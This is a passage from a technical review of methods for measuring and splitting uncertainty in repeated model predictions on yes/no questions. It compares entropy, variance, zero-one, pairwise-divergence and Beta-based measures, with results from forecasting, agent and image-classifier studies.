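The calibrator takes the question and one initial forecast, then outputs a distribution over the possible chances of "yes". Training on outcomes alone can't determine how wide this distribution should be, because a narrow and a wide distribution with the same mean have the same loss on a single yes/no outcome. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts.

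They sorted the questions by each measure and plotted the Brier score along the ranking. Stated confidence had little relation to the score. The variance of repeated forecasts did better, but it stopped separating good forecasts from bad ones among the most uncertain questions. The calibrator's variance tracked the score most consistently. They show the comparison only as curves and don't quantify how much better one measure is than another.

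The curves also don't show whether disagreement adds any information beyond the mean prediction. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.95. Any measure that tends to be high when the mean is near 0.5 will therefore track the Brier score. The variance of repeated forecasts and the variance of a Beta distribution both have the most room to be high there. Dai and colleagues did not include total entropy, the natural comparison.

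Their other results give a rough idea of how much error shows up as disagreement. If y is the outcome, then

average of (p_k − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + Var(p_k).

Averaging the runs therefore improves the Brier score by exactly their variance.

| Model | Runs | Single forecast | Average of the runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 0.157 | 0.151 | 4% |
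| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 0.185 | 0.169 | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 0.158 | 0.143 | 9% |

Disagreement between runs accounts for less than a tenth of every model's score. The rest comes from errors that the runs share and from chance in the events. These shares are approximate because the single forecast was made separately, at a temperature of zero.

The study's results also favor stated probabilities over token probabilities for running the exact split on forecasts. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, the probability of its "yes" token had a Brier score of 0.232, much worse than the 0.158 for its stated forecast. Dai and colleagues attribute this to reasoning pushing the token probabilities towards 0 or 1.

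Disagreement can also predict error because some questions are harder for any forecaster. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) examined 928 three-month price forecasts, mostly for shares, from the investment research company where he works. Each forecast combined the answers of Google's Gemini models to seven different prompts. He divided the forecasts into four groups by how much the seven answers disagreed, and compared each group's error with that of always predicting no change in price.

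| Disagreement | Error of the average forecast | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Second quarter | 13.1 points | 13.1 points |
| Third quarter | 16.1 points | 15.8 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 points | 21.2 points |

The models' predictions get worse as disagreement rises (middle column), but a rule that ignores the models gets worse at almost the same rate. The models disagreed more about volatile assets, which are hard to predict. After adjusting for past volatility and a few other factors, Ramdowar found no clear remaining link between disagreement and error.

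The forecasts were percentage returns, not answers to yes/no questions, and most were small. A forecast close to zero has nearly the same error as a forecast of no change, so the two columns were bound to look somewhat alike. The method still applies to yes/no questions, where a test could compare the model's error with that of a simple rule, such as always forecasting how often similar events happen, and check whether disagreement predicts the difference between the two errors.

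Ramdowar also found that the apparent value of agreement depended on how he combined the forecasts. When at least six of the seven forecasts agreed on a direction, the sign of their average was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when he scored the most common direction instead, accuracy in the low-agreement group rose to 54% and the high-agreement group's advantage disappeared. Averaging and majority voting can also give different answers to yes/no questions. If four runs give a probability of 0.6 and one gives 0.05, the mean is 0.49, so averaging gives "no" while a majority vote gives "yes".

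### Repeated answers without probabilities

Vote entropy is the easiest measure to test because it needs only the final answers. But it can't be used to test whether the epistemic term predicts mistakes better than total uncertainty does, because the two are equal when each run gives a yes or no instead of a probability.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave four models 130 prompts each: 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions, and 30 instructions with a checkable rule, such as writing about the weather without using digits. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers used the entropy of the five answers to predict whether the majority answer was wrong.

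| Model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.712–0.879 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.793 | 0.710–0.872 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.750 | 0.659–0.836 |
| GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.514–0.768 |

GPT-4o's interval is wide because the model made few mistakes on these prompts. An informative test of stronger models would need harder questions, or many more of them.

The AUROC was 0.963 on the instructions, compared with 0.680 on maths and 0.656 on multiple choice. The "answer" on the instructions was whether a program found that the reply had obeyed the rule. Five failures out of five would have zero entropy, so the high figure mainly shows that the models seldom failed every time. Arana and colleagues attribute it to the task being yes/no, but it doesn't show that vote entropy works especially well on yes/no questions. Anyone who has the program can find the bad replies without calculating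 entropy.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, compared how well agreement between repeated answers, token probabilities and stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. On school maths problems answered by Llama 3 8B, agreement had an AUROC of 0.891, token probabilities 0.694 and stated confidence 0.636. The gap between agreement and stated confidence was much smaller for GPT-4o on factual questions, where they scored 0.693 and 0.641.

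To find the cause of the disagreement, Nan and colleagues then collected ten answers to each question and used a second model to analyze the conflicting ones. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes answered Robert Borden, who left office that July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who replaced him. The explanations show that the model had the relevant facts and that the disagreement came from the ambiguity of "in 1920". Disagreement fell sharply when the researchers clarified questions that the second model had classified as ambiguous, but changed little when they clarified questions where it had attributed the disagreement to missing knowledge. Reading the answers can therefore help explain disagreement when the entropy doesn't show its cause.

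Relying on agreement is risky for medical questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by the agreement and entropy across repeated answers. The best models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were worse.

### Entropy within one run

The uncertainty within a single run, which the split counts entirely as aleatoric, can also predict mistakes. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) asked GPT-4o whether each of 100,000 news items was good or bad for a company's share price, and used the probability of the answer token as a measure of confidence. The model was right about 65% of the time on the fifth of items where it was most confident, and 51% of the time on the fifth where it was least confident. Chen and colleagues prefer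 this method to repeated queries, which they consider expensive, noisy and sensitive to temperature.

Stated probabilities also call for caution, because some of their variation between runs comes from which answer the model happened to write first. When they repeated the same news item, the model's stated confidence was about 0.03 higher, on average, if the randomly drawn answer was "positive" than if it was "negative".

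*When Thinking Hurts* compares how well uncertainty in the reasoning and uncertainty in the answer predict errors on POPE and HallusionBench, two sets of yes/no questions about images.

| Signal | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 0.554 | 0.602 |
| Entropy of the reasoning | 0.636 | 0.768 |
| Length of the reasoning | 0.686 | 0.630 |

The signal that the study labels epistemic (entropy in the reasoning) predicted mistakes better than the one it labels aleatoric. However, entropy in the reasoning also counts differences in wording, which the epistemic term in the split does not. On POPE, the number of tokens in the reasoning was a better predictor than either entropy. The study found that the model was more confident when it answered "yes" than when it answered "no", whether or not it was right. As a result, low answer entropy on POPE was a sign of a false "yes".

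### Ambiguous questions

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. On questions with several, Tomov and colleagues found that the epistemic term ranked errors no better than chance. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds the same weakness in a range of uncertainty scores, which work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. If several answers are valid, a model that knows them all gives varied answers and looks uncertain. When a question is ambiguous, models tend instead to choose one interpretation and answer confidently.

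Information about ambiguity can correct some of this. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trained error predictors that combine an uncertainty score with a signal of how ambiguous the question is. The signal improved predictions for every model, data set and uncertainty score in the study, and the best AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.904. This supports the idea that separating the sources of uncertainty is useful, but the separation was learned from questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear. Vashurin and colleagues likewise needed to add clarified questions to detect ambiguity with any success.

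### Agents

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several uncertainty measures on 15 combinations of models and benchmarks. The agent's stated confidence at its last step predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than token probabilities or the agent's average or maximum uncertainty over all steps. But on HLE, a set of very difficult exam questions, the entropy of answers grouped by meaning did better than last-step confidence for both models tested.

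Because a warning at the last step comes too late to prevent a mistake, Lin and colleagues measured calibration at several points during tasks of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The agents were also overconfident late in their tasks, but pooling the results from all stages hid this.

Lin and colleagues also found that an agent's mistakes at different steps are correlated, so confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the agent will complete the whole task correctly. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time. It will get all ten right 35% of the time if its mistakes are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together.

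Neither agent study reports a test of the entropy split. Repeated sampling would also take a lot of computation here, since ten runs of a 50-step task could require 500 steps to estimate the uncertainty of one result.

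## Would another measure suit yes/no questions better?

Measures other than entropy can also split the uncertainty in a set of per-run probabilities. The table shows six measures for the scattered set from earlier, whose runs gave 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.841 | 0.159 | 16% |
| Entropy of a fitted Beta distribution | 1 bit | 0.835 | 0.165 | 17% |
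| Variance | 0.25 | 0.198 | 0.052 | 21% |
| Range of entropies | 1 bit | 0.722 | 0.278 | 28% |
| Pairwise divergence | 1.179 bits | 0.841 | 0.338 | 29% |
| Zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |

The epistemic share of the uncertainty ranges from 16% to 40% for the same five runs, depending on the measure, so a reported percentage means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

The choice of measure matters less for total uncertainty. With two possible answers, the totals for entropy, variance and zero-one loss all rise as the mean prediction approaches 0.5, so they rank questions in the same order. Someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust can use any of the three.

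### Variance

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, an answer with probability p of "yes" has variance p(1 − p). The split is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + Var(p_k).

It holds because the average of p_k² is p̄² + Var(p_k). For the scattered set, 0.25 = 0.198 + 0.052.

Sale and colleagues define uncertainty as unavoidable loss. With squared error as the loss, their definition gives these terms, so they suit forecasts that will be scored with the Brier score. The epistemic term is the expected increase in Brier score from forecasting the mean of the runs' probabilities when one run's probability is the right one.

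Variance gives a spread in probabilities the same weight wherever it occurs, whereas entropy gives the same spread more weight near 0 and 1. The extra weight suits an insurer setting premiums for rare events, but not a forecaster scored on squared error.

Switching to variance doesn't resolve Wimmer and colleagues' main objection, that the epistemic term measures conflict more than ignorance. A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin has an epistemic variance of 1/12. One who knows only that the coin has two identical sides has 1/4, three times as much. Sale and colleagues prove that the variance split has most of the properties on Wimmer and colleagues' list, but they don't claim that its epistemic term is largest for the forecaster who knows nothing.

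In one set of tests on image classifiers, variance and entropy performed about equally well. The epistemic term's AUROC for recognising unfamiliar images was 0.882 with variance and 0.895 with entropy on one pair of data sets, and 0.761 and 0.760 on another.

Variance needs numerical answers, and yes/no answers can be coded as 0 and 1. For graded answers such as credit ratings, numbering the grades assumes they are equally far apart. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) instead build their measures for ordered grades from yes/no splits.

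### An exact correction for few runs

The strongest practical argument for variance is that its bias is easy to remove. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by K − 1 instead of K makes the epistemic term right on average for any number of runs. For the scattered set, this raises the epistemic term from 0.052 to 0.065. The aleatoric term is a plain average and needs no correction. The corrected total is 0.263, which is above the maximum of 0.25. Single estimates can overshoot in this way, as they can with the jackknife.

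Variance also allows an exact correction when each p_k comes from a few votes. Entropy allows no such correction because it isn't a polynomial in p, but p(1 − p) is one of degree two, so two votes per trace are enough. If s of the m votes after a trace are yes, then

s(m − s) / (m(m − 1))

equals p(1 − p) on average. To estimate the variance between traces, compute the variance of the shares of yeses, dividing by K − 1, and subtract the average of this quantity divided by m.

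Suppose five traces with four votes each give 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 yeses. Putting the shares directly into the entropy formula gives an epistemic term of 0.075 bits. The shares have a variance of 0.031, but chance alone would produce about 0.075, so the corrected estimate is −0.044. A true variance can't be negative, but an estimate can, and here it means that the votes show no sign of real disagreement among the traces. An average over many questions should include the negative estimates, since replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

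### The chance of picking the wrong answer

A user who must answer yes or no will choose the more likely answer and be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Using this error rate in place of entropy gives the zero-one split. For the scattered set, the mean prediction gives an error rate of 0.5. If one of the runs is right and the user knows which, the error rate is 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2, depending on the run. The average of these, 0.3, is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.2 is epistemic.

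The epistemic term is zero whenever all the runs favour the same answer. If two runs give "yes" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, the entropy-based epistemic term is 0.241 bits, but both runs favour "yes", so finding out which is right wouldn't change the answer. The zero is correct if the only decision is which answer to give, but misleading if the user might use the probability in another way, such as to decide the size of a bet.

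Unequal costs also change the result. Suppose an unnecessary test costs 1 unit and a missed illness costs 9, which makes testing worthwhile above a probability of 10%. If two runs give probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3, the ordinary zero-one term is zero because "no illness" is the likelier answer in both, but only the second run justifies testing. Testing on the basis of the mean, 0.175, has an expected cost of 0.825. Knowing which run was right would reduce this to 0.45 (no test) if it was the first or 0.7 (test) if it was the second, an average of 0.575. The epistemic term is the difference, 0.25, which is also the most that a user should pay to find out which run was right.

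### How the measure changes a benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, present a software package for measuring uncertainty, and use it to test how much results depend on the measure. They took nine methods of getting several predictions from an image classifier, kept the predictions fixed and changed only the split. The classifiers had learned from one collection of small photographs, and the epistemic term had to pick out photographs from another. These are the AUROCs for four of the methods:

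| Source of the predictions | Entropy | Brier (twice the variance) | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| Networks trained to be diverse | 0.879 | 0.795 | 0.600 |
| Random units switched off | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.608 |
| Weights drawn from an approximate posterior | 0.828 | 0.812 | 0.682 |

The networks trained to be diverse ranked second of the nine methods with entropy, eighth with the Brier split and seventh with the zero-one split. Sampling from the posterior ranked eighth with entropy but fourth with the zero-one split. The choice of measure could therefore change which method a study recommends. The zero-one split did worst because the predictions agreed on the most likely class for most images, familiar or not, which made the epistemic term exactly zero.

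Hofman and colleagues used total uncertainty to decide when to abstain, and the three measures gave nearly the same results. With only two possible answers, the results would have been identical.

### Comparing the runs in pairs

In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) object that the usual epistemic term compares each run with the mean as if the mean were the truth, though it may match none of the candidates. For example, runs at 0 and 1 average 0.5, even when both hypotheses rule out 0.5. Schweighofer and colleagues instead compare the runs with each other by averaging D(p_j‖p_k) over all pairs.

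The new term is never smaller than the old one. The divergence between two runs is

D(p_j‖p_k) = −h(p_j) − p_j log p_k − (1 − p_j) log(1 − p_k).

Averaging over j turns h(p_j) into the aleatoric term and p_j into p̄. The last two terms then equal h(p̄) + D(p̄‖p_k), by the definition of the divergence. Averaging over k as well gives

average of D(p_j‖p_k) = epistemic term + average of D(p̄‖p_k).

For the scattered set, this is 0.159 + 0.179 = 0.338 bits. The aleatoric term is unchanged, so the total is 1.179 bits, which exceeds the maximum entropy of a yes/no answer, 1 bit.

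The pairwise term has no upper limit. For one run at 0.01 and one at 0.99 it is 3.25 bits, and for 0.001 and 0.999 it is 4.97 bits, while the usual term stays below 1 bit in both cases. It is infinite if one run gives exactly 1 and another gives 0.99. This makes it a poor choice for stated probabilities, since models often state 100%. It also can't be used with hard votes, because it is infinite whenever two votes conflict.

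Schweighofer and colleagues' objection is weaker than it looks, because the usual term doesn't require the mean to be true. It measures the expected loss from forecasting with the mean when one of the runs is true, which is the loss faced by someone who averages the runs. The pairwise term measures the expected loss from forecasting with one randomly chosen run when another randomly chosen run is true. Someone who asks the model once and acts on the reply faces this loss. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) similarly treats the existing measures as special cases of one general measure, each correct under its own assumptions.

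In tests on photographs that were unfamiliar or unusually hard to classify, the pairwise term had a higher AUROC than the usual one in seven of eight comparisons. Most gains were small. The largest was from 0.694 to 0.813, but the aleatoric term alone reached 0.818 in that test.

The pairwise average can also be corrected exactly for a small number of runs. Leaving out each run's comparison with itself makes the estimate right on average, and raises the value for the scattered set from 0.338 to 0.422 bits.

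### Using only the most extreme runs

Another approach treats every probability between the lowest and highest values from the runs as possible. The total uncertainty is the highest entropy in that range, the aleatoric term is the lowest, and the epistemic term is the difference. The scattered set covers 0.2 to 0.8, so the total is 1 bit, the aleatoric term is h(0.2) = 0.722 bits and the epistemic term is 0.278 bits.

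Hofman and colleagues applied this measure and the usual split to the same ten networks. This measure was better at recognising unfamiliar images. With classifiers of small photographs, its AUROC was 0.918, against 0.901 for the usual split. With classifiers of larger photographs, it was 0.800 against 0.783.

Its weakness with repeated sampling is that one odd run can determine the result. If nineteen runs give 0.5 and one gives 0, the epistemic term is the full 1 bit, compared with 0.048 bits for the usual split. Extra runs can widen the range but never narrow it, so the term tends to grow as the user collects more.

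### Fitting a Beta distribution

A Beta distribution describes a spread of probabilities between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. To fit it to a set of runs, match the mean and the variance:

a + b = p̄(1 − p̄)/Var(p_k) − 1, and a = p̄(a + b).

The average entropy under the fitted distribution has an exact formula in nats,

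ψ(a + b + 1) − p̄ ψ(a + 1) − (1 − p̄) ψ(b + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Standard statistical software includes it. If a and b are both 1, every probability is equally likely, and the formula gives ψ(3) − ψ(2). Since ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, this is half a nat, the value that integration gave earlier for the forecaster who knows nothing about a coin.

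For the scattered set, the Beta fit gives a = b = 1.90, an aleatoric term of 0.835 bits and an epistemic term of 0.165 bits. Using the corrected variance, 0.065, raises the epistemic term to 0.211 bits. The jackknife gave an epistemic term of 0.196 bits, but its total was 1.038 bits, while the total from the Beta fit can't exceed 1 bit.

Fitting the Beta model adds little when the user has plenty of exact probabilities, because the user can average the entropies directly. It is more useful when each trace has only two votes, which leave the entropy split undetermined. In the earlier example, where the epistemic term could be 0.296 or 0.360 bits for the same mean and variance, the Beta model gives 0.314 bits. That figure depends on an assumed shape for the distribution, which the votes cannot confirm.

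The formula also applies to models that output a Beta distribution directly, such as the forecasting calibrator that Dai and colleagues trained.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

All the measures so far use only the probabilities from independent runs. If every run gives 0.5 for both the coin and the football match, epistemic uncertainty is zero by every measure for both questions. Distinguishing the two questions requires a different kind of query.

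Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, put a possible answer in the prompt, ask the question again, and measure how much the model's answer changes. They reason that correct answers don't depend on what someone else has answered, so if the model's answer depends heavily on the one in the prompt, its answers can't match the true distribution.

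Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave London a probability of almost 100% when asked for the capital of the UK, and still about 96% after the prompt had repeated 100 times that another answer was Paris. When asked for the national instrument of Ireland, it first gave the harp, the right answer, 94%, but repeating "uilleann pipes" in the prompt quickly brought that close to zero. When several answers were right, as with "Name a city in the UK", the alternatives kept a fairly large probability.

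For a yes/no question, the method needs three probabilities of "yes": one without a hint, one with "yes" as the hint and one with "no" as the hint. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The mutual information between the first and second answers is then 1 − h(0.9) = 0.531 bits. This is the usual epistemic term, except that the answer given as a hint replaces the run. If the probability stays at 0.5 after either hint, as it should for a fair coin, the mutual information is zero.

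Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues prove that this quantity is a lower bound on the divergence between the model's pair of answers and the true pair. A low value therefore doesn't show that the model is right, since a model that is confidently wrong also gives the same answer when the prompt contains a hint.

A high value can be misleading too, because the bound covers both answers together. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to a fair coin landing heads, but copies whatever answer it sees in the prompt 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.531 bits, but all the error is in the second answer, which the user never needed. The method therefore can't separate ignorance from a general tendency to copy answers from the prompt.

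When most of the open-ended test questions had one right answer, the new method did about as well as the entropy of ten answers grouped by meaning. The researchers then added questions with many right answers, such as those asking for a type of some object. With thresholds set for the same target error rate, the entropy method gave no answer to nearly all the questions on which Gemini's answers varied most, while the new method answered many more of them with few mistakes. Gemini was almost always right on the added questions, so this mainly shows that the method can recognise harmless variety. The researchers didn't test yes/no questions.

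### Training on pairs of real answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train the model so that its reaction to a hint has a definite meaning. Each training question comes with two independent real answers. The model predicts the first, then predicts the second after seeing the first. A model that already knows the true probability gains nothing from the hint, while one that lacks knowledge learns to use it. For "yes", the estimated epistemic variance is

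P(yes) × [P(yes after seeing a yes) − P(yes)].

| Question | P(yes) | P(yes) after seeing a real "yes" | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Will a coin with a 90% bias in an unknown direction land heads? | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Did the home side win a match already played? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

A second toss of the fair coin is independent of the first, but a second record of the match always repeats the result. A well-trained model would learn this difference, even though it forecasts 0.5 in all three cases.

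Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs of answers are calibrated, the estimated variance equals the average squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. If the estimate is 0.0001, for example, at least 95% of such questions have a true probability within 4.5 percentage points of the forecast. This is consistent with Tomov and colleagues' proof that a forecast's error can't be determined from the forecast alone, because the second answer adds information about the true probability. For yes/no questions, a separate set of paired answers can also provide valid but wider limits when the model is poorly calibrated.

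The method was tested on photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, by comparing the estimated squared error with the actual squared error. A harder version of the task added more classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

| Method | Task | Estimated error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate networks | Standard | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Eight separate networks | Harder | 0.014 | 0.148 |
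| Best model trained on pairs | Standard | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Best model trained on pairs | Harder | 0.153 | 0.150 |

Disagreement between the eight networks didn't increase when their error almost tripled, while the estimate from paired training stayed close to the truth. This is strong evidence for the method on images. The evidence on language is weaker, because it comes from a tiny model trained on statements about the digits of π. There, the method filtered out false statements at least as well as the other methods tested, but it occasionally gave wildly wrong confidence values.

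The main obstacle is the data. Two doctors can label the same scan, but tomorrow's weather happens only once, so a forecasting model has no second independent outcome to learn from. Someone who can only send questions to a finished model can't use the method.

### Choosing a measure

| Use | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Finding the answers most likely to be wrong | Total uncertainty, by entropy, variance or zero-one loss |
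| Forecasts judged by the Brier score | Variance |
| Bets or premiums where small probabilities matter | Entropy |
| A single decision with known costs | Zero-one loss, weighted by the costs |
| Acting on one run without averaging | Pairwise divergence, if no run reports 0 or 1 |
| A few votes per trace | Corrected variance |
| Ignorance that the runs don't reveal | Paired training, or hints in the prompt as a rough check |

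The entropy-based epistemic term has the best theoretical case for choosing which examples to label, but Hofman and colleagues' results are discouraging. On one artificial data set, choosing examples by the epistemic term of ten networks gave an average accuracy of 78.3% over the course of training. Choosing by total uncertainty gave 85.7%, and a single network with randomly chosen examples reached 87.5%. On a set of photographs, the epistemic term and total uncertainty did equally well. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from any one data set.
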